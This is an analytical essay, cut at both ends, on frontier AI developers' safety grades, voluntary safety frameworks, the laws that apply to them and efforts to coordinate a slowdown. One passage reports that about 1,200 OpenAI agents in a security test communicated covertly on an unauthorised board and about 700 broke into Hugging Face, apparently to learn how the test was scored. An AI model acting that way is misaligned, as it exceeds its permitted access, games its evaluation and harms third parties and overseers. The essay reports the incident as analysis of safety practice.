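| Anthropic | no | 2.66 | yes | signed | signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | no | 2.28 | yes | signed | signed | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | no | 2.01 | yes | signed | signed | C+ |
| Meta | no | 1.32 | yes | signed | declined | D+ |
| Zhipu | no | 0.88 | no | signed | no public position | F |
| Alibaba | no | 0.87 | no | not signed | no public position | F |
| xAI | yes | 0.65 | yes | signed | safety chapter only | D- |
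| DeepSeek | yes | 0.47 | no | not signed | no public position | F |
| Mistral | yes | 0.33 | no | signed | signed | F |

The three companies that failed are the only three in the index that started after ChatGPT's release. They scored 0.48 on average, compared with 1.67 for the other six. But age doesn't fully explain the scores, because Zhipu and Alibaba were in the field before ChatGPT and scored only slightly higher than xAI.

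Some of the gap may also come from differences in disclosure. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu) averaged 1.83, while the four that did not averaged 0.58. A company with poor practices has less to report, so its silence is some evidence of poor practices, but the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company is withholding information or neglecting safety.

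The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Their views may make the grades harsh overall, but do not obviously favour older companies over newer ones. Other ratings are only a partial check on these grades, because the institute borrowed its framework indicators from one by the non-profit SaferAI and some of its research data from another, AI Lab Watch.

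Even the leading companies did poorly in some areas. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control AI far more capable than people. None ran controlled trials of whether its current flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none let a fully independent party review its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing finished.

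### xAI

On paper, xAI has done more than the other two newcomers in the index. The reviewers' main complaint was that its framework has little effect. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it gives nobody clear authority to act when a model crosses one and has no procedure for taking a breach into account when deciding on a release. The reviewers also found no tests of how well Grok could do AI research, and no evidence of a substantial safety team.

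Grok's failures have been unusually public. In May 2025 it brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler on X. xAI released Grok 4 the same week but did not publish a safety report on it until about six weeks later. The institute's reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children on a large scale and fake nude pictures of real people.

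Established developers can also be late with safety reports. Google took about three weeks to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025, although it had far more staff than xAI.

xAI's overall grade fell from D to F between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition. The fall may overstate how much its practices changed. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work in the summer, and xAI stopped answering the questionnaire.

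In Polborn's model, developers relax their restrictions until they match their loosest rival. This has not happened with everyday harms, for which the summer grades range from B- for Anthropic to F for xAI, probably because a company loses few customers by refusing to produce abusive images and may gain some. The model applies better to restrictions that customers dislike, such as refusals to help with legitimate security research.

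### Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu

Mistral came last, although it had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Companies that signed in Seoul were supposed to have frameworks ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, but Mistral still had not published one 16 months after the summit. The reviewers also criticised its leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Its customers can see the weights, adapt the model and add whatever safety controls they need, and it considers this a check on the power of a few companies. This is a reasonable defence against a low score for built-in restrictions, but it does not explain the missing framework, because a company that releases open weights can still publish what it tests for before release.

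DeepSeek has not published a safety framework or signed the Seoul commitments. Its record matters more than Mistral's because DeepSeek's models are stronger, and it cannot recall their weights after release.

Zhipu's record is mixed. It answered the questionnaire and was more open than the other Chinese companies in the index. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. No leader of any other company in the index signed. But Zhipu has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

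The reviewers described Zhipu's reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". Chinese companies have less reason to write voluntary policies, since they need official approval to release a model to the public. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules so that they would not judge the companies by Western norms alone. But approval to offer a chatbot in China does not replace a plan for dangers the regulators may not have considered.

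### The newcomers without a grade

The safety index leaves out Moonshot, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. The institute chose companies mainly from a public ranking of models on 11 April 2026, and kept some from earlier editions. Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, so the safety ratings omit the newcomer then closest to the frontier.

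Thinking Machines Lab has released too few models to have much of a safety record, but its plan to have outsiders test Inkling 2 Small before releasing the weights was encouraging, because that is the most important time to test an open model.

Safe Superintelligence, which has promised to keep safety ahead of capability, has released nothing for outsiders to test. Its staff may be unusually careful, and having no product removes one source of pressure. But most safety practices that outsiders can check, such as publishing a report with each model, begin when a company releases something. A company that intends to go straight to superintelligence could do its most dangerous work before those practices apply.

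### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, computer security, and AI that improves itself. It sets two levels of capability for each, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

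In April 2025 it added an exception. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this sentence. The full rule, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is stricter. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It can then change "the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area", but only if three conditions hold:

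- the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it
- OpenAI keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

The reasoning is that a safeguard protects fewer people once the same danger is available elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that plans cyberattacks, attackers can use it when ChatGPT refuses to help them. But a second source still adds some danger, because it may be easier to use or reach many more people. OpenAI itself decides whether the increase is "meaningful".

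The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it does not stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards almost to that developer's level. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and its least careful rival at 3. The clause could let OpenAI drop to just above 3. Each additional frontier developer could also trigger the clause, so if a newcomer then released a similar model with safeguards rated 1, OpenAI could drop again.

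OpenAI loosened other rules at the same time. It removed political persuasion and similar risks from the framework and said it would handle them through its other policies. The earlier framework allowed OpenAI to release only models rated "medium" risk or lower, while the new version also allows models rated "High" if they have adequate safeguards. This change is smaller than it sounds because OpenAI based the old rating on the risk that remained after safeguards.

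### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It listed the precautions that each level of capability would require and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

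| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, has strong safety measures | to match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it does |
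| A competitor has a better safety measure, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model would meet it if, for example, it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In the first situation, Anthropic says it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

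The table leaves a large gap, because Anthropic has not promised to delay at all if it is level with its competitors and at least one of them is careless. These conditions fit the industry of 2026 quite well, since Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level.

A larger field also makes the second promise less likely to apply, because it applies only if every competitor with such a model has strong measures. If each independently has an 80% chance of having them, the chance that all do is 64% with two competitors and 21% with seven. Only developers that can build such a model count, so Mistral's poor record would matter only if Mistral could build one.

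Anthropic's own explanation is mainly about competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

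Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that the next level of precautions would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves. He sees no way to do that within two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models almost as severely. In his view, this put the company under enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not reached the threshold for those precautions. He does not think anyone gave in to the pressure, but he considers it a flaw in the rule that it made honest risk assessment so difficult.

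He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone enough to make them act. Anthropic applied stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still could not show that the risk was high.

This account comes from the new policy's designer, who has an interest in presenting it well. His criticism of the old rules is still persuasive, but it depends on competition more than he suggests, because a company without rivals could have taken the years it needed.

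The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its precautions if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic widened the exception in 2024. They also found that the 2026 revision lowered none of the precautions already in place. Anthropic gave up a commitment to stronger ones later, and in exchange promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some that only its own staff use.

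Williams and Freund came to prefer the honest version to a promise Anthropic would probably have broken. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were divided. One wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's average grade for its framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect that July, still included the section on competitors.

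### Which rivals did they have in mind?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a rival. OpenAI added its clause three months after DeepSeek released R1 and two months after xAI released Grok 3, which suggests that newcomers may have prompted it. A newcomer's open model also fits the clause closely, since users can remove most safeguards once they have the weights. But OpenAI had competed with Google and Anthropic for much longer, so the clause could also be a response to them.

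Karnofsky writes that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. In February 2026, that description could have fit OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic would probably have needed the change even without the newcomers. OpenAI and Google were close enough to overtake it during a long pause, and neither had promised to pause too. The newcomers did strengthen the case for the change, because xAI had the weakest safety record of the developers near the front.

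Military work is a more concrete example of competition between incumbents, in this case Anthropic and its oldest rival, OpenAI. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves wide room for military use.

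Anthropic's refusal also helped it commercially, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. A company can therefore lose one customer through restraint and gain many others. But this works only for safety decisions that the public can see and understand, and hardly any customers will read about how well a company protects its model weights.

The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had also in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. All four companies that cancelled or weakened these commitments were incumbents, but most newcomers had never promised to pause.

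### What spread, and what went wrong at the older companies

Some practices have spread from incumbents to newcomers. Since Anthropic published its policy in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. About half of the companies that had promised a framework by the Paris summit met the deadline. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, noted that week that xAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among them, but he called the frameworks mostly toothless. Still, xAI might well have had no framework without the incumbents' example.

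Written safety policies can change what a company does. Karnofsky says that without its policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. But Anthropic has many staff who care about safety, and a similar policy probably achieves less at a company where nobody has the job of enforcing it.

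Some of the worst failures have happened at the most experienced companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

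In the index the institute published that same month, reviewers had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. They had noted that OpenAI did much of its checking after staff had started using a model, which is close to what went wrong. But their grades mostly measured how many tests the company ran and how much it disclosed. A developer can do well on both and still fail to contain its own agents. The ratings are more useful for identifying companies that do very little than for showing that the leaders are safe.

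OpenAI's response does not look like a race to the bottom. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting its framework and adding monitoring that raised its computing costs by about 20%. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reports that OpenAI also paused some frontier training after deciding that its Astra system might have reached the Critical level in computer security. The rewrite fulfilled a commitment in the 2025 framework, which said that OpenAI would update it before any model reached that level.

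These were expensive steps for a company in such a close contest, but they probably did not delay it much, since it released GPT-6 Astra in September. In November OpenAI said it was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026), but it took a serious and embarrassing incident to bring this about. The Financial Times also reported that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

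There is no good evidence that newcomers caused the break-in. OpenAI might have isolated its agents more carefully if it had been in less of a hurry, but its closest competitors, Anthropic and Google, were not newcomers either. A field made up only of older companies would still have had serious failures. Those companies also face claims over ordinary products. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they link to chatbots, and a jury found against Meta for $375 million in a case about children's safety.

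### Which developers do the laws reach?

Because companies can easily change voluntary promises, it matters which companies have legal duties. Three laws apply to much of the field, and all three use training compute to determine which models they cover.

| Law | Compute used to train the model | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | more than 100 trillion trillion operations | more than $500 million a year for the fullest duties |
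| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | more than 100 trillion trillion operations | more than $500 million a year for the fullest duties |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | more than 10 trillion trillion operations | none |

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model or started to. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue, including that of companies that control it or that it controls, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and only they can be fined for breaking these rules, up to $1 million per violation.

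New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both states define a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

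The compute thresholds miss some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 took between 4 and 6 trillion trillion operations each, below even the EU's threshold, although all three models scored close to GPT-5. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its training would have taken about 11 trillion trillion operations, just above the EU's threshold and about a ninth of California's.

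xAI meets both of California's tests. Grok 4 was far above the compute line on Epoch AI's estimate, and SpaceX's revenue counts because SpaceX owns the company. Moonshot probably meets neither. Its revenue was about $300 million a year in June 2026, and its known models fall below the compute line, although the much larger Kimi K3 may have come closer.

A company with billions in capital and no revenue can be exempt from most of these rules. Safe Superintelligence, for example, does not have to publish a framework in California, no matter how large a model it trains. Nvidia's revenue would count toward its total only if Nvidia's stake gave it control of the company. If Safe Superintelligence crossed the compute threshold, it would have to report critical incidents but could not be fined for failing to do so. It would have to publish a report only when it released a model.

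The EU's law has no revenue test, but its main duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so it also requires little of a company that releases nothing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with no turnover would therefore face at most €15 million, which is less than 1% of what Safe Superintelligence has raised. The EU's power to keep a model off the market would be a stronger threat.

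The laws have made some of the incumbents' voluntary practices compulsory. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws, and xAI must now keep a framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its voluntary policy, to meet the Californian and European rules. It can rewrite the voluntary policy but would still have to satisfy those rules.

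SB 53 may have the unwelcome side effect of encouraging large developers to promise less, because it lets California fine them for breaking their own frameworks. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Neither the company nor Karnofsky gives the risk of fines as a reason, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate document for its legal duties, so the timing may be a coincidence.

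Lawmakers could extend the law to companies without revenue by using spending on compute as an alternative test. That would cover Safe Superintelligence long before it had a product, though the state would need figures that private companies rarely publish.

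## Does a larger field make it harder to agree on restraint?

Agreement gets harder as the field grows, especially if developers want to hold back for a long time. Three or four American companies could probably manage a slowdown of a few months among themselves. A slowdown of several years would also need China's developers and some of the newcomers, and few of them have joined the leaders' agreements.

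### More developers to watch

Suppose several developers agree to slow down, and each wants to check that all the others are complying. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n developers, so three developers form 3 pairs, five form 10 and ten form 45. Each pair would have to decide how much to show each other of their data centres and unreleased models, which companies normally hide from competitors.

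A shared inspector makes checking much easier. If ten developers all admit the same outside evaluator, they need ten sets of inspections instead of 45 pairwise arrangements, and none has to reveal its secrets to a rival. Checking can therefore stay manageable in a large field, as long as every developer trusts the evaluator.

Differences in aims are harder to overcome. An agreement to slow down tends to preserve the existing ranking, which benefits the leader. Musk founded xAI to challenge OpenAI and Google, and Mistral's founders wanted Europe to have a serious contender. Either company would give up much of its purpose by accepting today's ranking.

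### The unilateralist's curse

Some harmful acts, such as releasing the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, need only one willing developer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose every developer means well and tries to judge whether a release would do more good than harm. Some will judge it too favourably and others too harshly. If each can act alone, the most optimistic developer decides for everybody, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly mistaken.

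Suppose the release would be harmful, and each of n developers independently has a 10% chance of going ahead. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead rises quickly with n.

| Developers | At least one goes ahead, if they decide independently | If half of each one's 10% comes from a shared error | If all follow their average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
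| 3 | 27% | 19% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | less than 0.01% |

Real developers do not decide independently, because they read the same research and use similar tests. The shared-error column assumes a 5% chance that something they all rely on, such as a faulty safety test, leads every developer to go ahead. Otherwise each developer makes its own mistakes, often enough to bring its total chance of going ahead to 10%. If all their errors were shared, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 10% however many developers there were, but they would all go ahead at once.

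One developer's caution can also tempt another to release, because the second would have the market to itself. If each developer is most eager to release when the others are holding back, they will tend to release in different circumstances. If each has a 10% chance of releasing, the chance that at least one does could then be as high as 30% with three developers, 50% with five and 100% with ten.

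The last column assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Developers that acted on the average of their judgements would almost never release the model by mistake. A larger field would do better than a small one, because averaging more judgements cancels out more of the errors. But this works only if the developer keenest to release the model accepts the group's decision.

The risk also depends on how cautious the newcomers are. If three developers each have a 10% chance of going ahead, adding a fourth with a 40% chance raises the probability that at least one does from 27% to 56%, about as much as adding five more developers at 10%. The weak safety practices of most newcomers are therefore a bigger concern than their number.

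ChatGPT's release was partly a case of this kind. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have released a product just before ChatGPT but waited, because it was not sure it wanted to start a race. He thinks the decision had real commercial costs. It also delayed things very little, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. But OpenAI did not knowingly dismiss the danger of a race, because its staff expected so few users that they probably did not think the launch would start one.

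### How restraint can attract newcomers

An agreement to slow down can also encourage competition from developers outside it. When producers of any good agree to limit output, outsiders can gain by supplying the shortfall. If the leading AI companies halved their speed and everyone else kept their usual pace, a developer four months behind would catch up in eight months. Investors who had thought the leaders were too far ahead to catch would have a reason to reconsider. Employees who disagreed with the slowdown could leave and start a rival, as former OpenAI staff have done for other reasons.

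New developers take time to catch up, however. Mistral, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab took between five and 17 months to release a first model, and none of those models was the best of its day. If a slowdown lasted only a few months, a company founded in response would have little effect before it ended. If it lasted several years, such companies could undo the agreement.

### The pause letter of 2023

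The first prominent call for joint restraint after ChatGPT was an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it in the same month he incorporated xAI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, nor, it seems, did the head of any leading Chinese developer, and training continued.

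The six-month pause would hardly have slowed xAI, even if everyone had complied. xAI had no model yet, so it could have used the time to hire researchers, buy chips and train anything up to GPT-4's level. It released its first model in November, after the pause would have ended. Mistral was founded in April, too late to sign the letter in March, and its first model was far too weak for the pause to cover.

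The pause would still have achieved the letter's aim of stopping anyone from training a model more powerful than GPT-4. But more companies would have been close to the frontier at the end of the six months than at the beginning, so any second agreement would have needed more companies to sign.

Amodei objected to the letter for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. Models then could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are much more useful to study.

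### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and as of September 2026 the news list on the Forum's website showed no new members since then. None of its members is Chinese or was founded after ChatGPT's release.

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can build or deploy frontier models at scale and have a proven commitment to safety, according to its *Membership* page. Mistral and DeepSeek might fail the safety requirement, and Safe Superintelligence would struggle to prove that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. These requirements probably make it easier for members to trust one another, but they can also keep out the companies whose practices most need improving.

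Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities, as the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains. If one company finds a way around its safeguards, for example, the others can check whether it works on their models too. Members do not promise to slow down. Sharing warnings is much easier to agree on, because each member gains from the warnings and gives up little by sending them. A newcomer outside the Forum may not receive them.

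Some newcomers have joined broader efforts. xAI and Mistral, for example, signed the Seoul commitments, though Mistral had not kept its promise by mid-2026.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow down and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are...*.

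A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that day has 1,134 signatories.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The 18 others included six people from Thinking Machines Lab, three from a start-up called Inherent, and one each from Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Humans&, EleutherAI and Imbue. That leaves at most three from xAI, Safe Superintelligence and every Chinese developer combined, and probably none. People could sign anonymously, and 267 did, so fear of an employer's reaction only partly explains the low number. The statement may also have spread among people who knew one another, and signatories were asking the American government for help, which would have put off staff in China.

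Thinking Machines Lab is the exception among the newcomers. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, was first on the list and wrote that the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. He added that he would like them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Common knowledge matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model because two firms may both prefer to hold back but will race if each expects the other to. A nonbinding statement can therefore help by changing what companies expect of one another.

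Even the people who signed wanted different things. Dylan Moore of OpenAI thought America should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China, which he said had shown a desire to cooperate on safety. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines Lab feared that many plans for a slowdown would leave control of AI in a few hands. A slowdown run by three large companies might satisfy Moore but is what Drago wants to avoid, and newcomers have reason to share his view.

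OpenAI's leaders supported the idea of pacing. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In early September, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios quotes him in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which covers GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model OpenAI had released a few days before.

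### Amodei's plan

Later that month Amodei proposed three steps in his essay. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as its own employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

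The plan uses shared inspectors to address the difficulty of checking, and it leaves the problem of China to the last step. Newcomers in democratic countries would have to take part in the second step. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier company to admit evaluators, so that each newcomer wouldn't have to be persuaded separately.

Anthropic's closest rivals were already discussing something similar but less demanding. Within days of the essay, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modelling it on FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulatory body. The planned name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority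 for Frontier AI*, 2026). The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

None of those three companies was a newcomer. Nvidia leads a rival group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which more than 30 companies had joined by late July. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed out of it (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). If the two groups write different rules, a developer can join the one with less demanding rules.

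On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which begins from the fact that a "sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI. He concludes that a careful company should set an example for the others. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, and wants American law to require pacing.

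Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sets this example by staying near the front, which also pushes everyone else to go faster. He considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doubts that spreading them is worth the extra speed. Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can still influence others from second place, though less strongly.

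Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve the capabilities of later ones.

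The delay probably hurt Anthropic more than it slowed AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Making the 14-day wait permanent would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for all frontier developers, would postpone it by about two months. These forecasts are uncertain and come from one model, but they suggest that a rule for everyone could achieve much more than one careful company can. By early December it was too soon to say whether any rival would copy Anthropic's delay.

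### The White House Accord

One newcomer, xAI, did sign the next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies announced on 29 September 2026. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and all the Chinese developers did not sign, nor did Microsoft or Amazon.

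The one-page Accord recommends four practices:

- internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and can stop them from launching cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an outside auditor to check that they work
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

Deutscher notes that the companies already followed several of these. The Accord does not call for them to slow down, and Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

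The Accord's light terms probably helped persuade Musk to join. A developer that is behind can accept an auditor and still have a chance of catching up, but a limit on speed would threaten its whole strategy. The Accord may still lead to real changes at xAI, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticised because they could find no substantial safety team there.

### Is it enough for the leaders to agree?

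The absence of most newcomers from an agreement on restraint would matter little if they could not get far without the leaders. Three companies held the top places in November 2026, and an agreement among three would need only three pairwise checks. Followers depend on the leaders' published methods and on learning from their models' outputs, so if the leaders slowed down, the followers should slow down too.

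They also need chips, which come from very few suppliers. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands makes nearly all the machines needed to produce them. If these suppliers enforced an agreement, it could restrain even developers that hadn't signed it.

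The measured gaps show how much time the leaders could gain. The best open models were about four months behind in 2026, and the best Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Suppose the gap is G months and a share d of the followers' progress depends on the leaders' progress. If the leaders stop completely, the followers continue at 1 − d times their previous speed and catch up after G/(1 − d) months.

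Slowing down gains as much time as stopping. Suppose G is four months and d is one half. If the leaders go at half speed, the followers drop to three-quarters of their normal speed and take 16 months to catch up. In that time the leaders make eight months' progress, so safety researchers gain eight extra months, the same as from a complete stop.

| Share of followers' progress that depends on the leaders | Extra time with a four-month gap | Extra time with a seven-month gap |
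|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 28 months |

Nobody has measured this share. Chinese developers have used distillation, which suggests the share is well above zero, but DeepSeek and Moonshot also make important advances of their own. The share would probably shrink during a long slowdown, as followers got used to working without new models to copy. Scarce chips limit developers less reliably than they seem to, since Moonshot got close to Grok 4 with about 1/85 as much training compute.

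Agreement among the leaders could therefore gain several months, perhaps a year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but that much time is at or beyond the limit of what the leaders could gain alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, an agreement that leaves out China cannot gain enough time to do that.

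The American government has used China's lag in AI to argue against slowing down at all. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported. This is a good argument against stopping for years without China, but a weak one against using part of an existing lead to slow down. The two governments had also begun to cooperate on safety in a small way. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

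### Why competition law gets in the way

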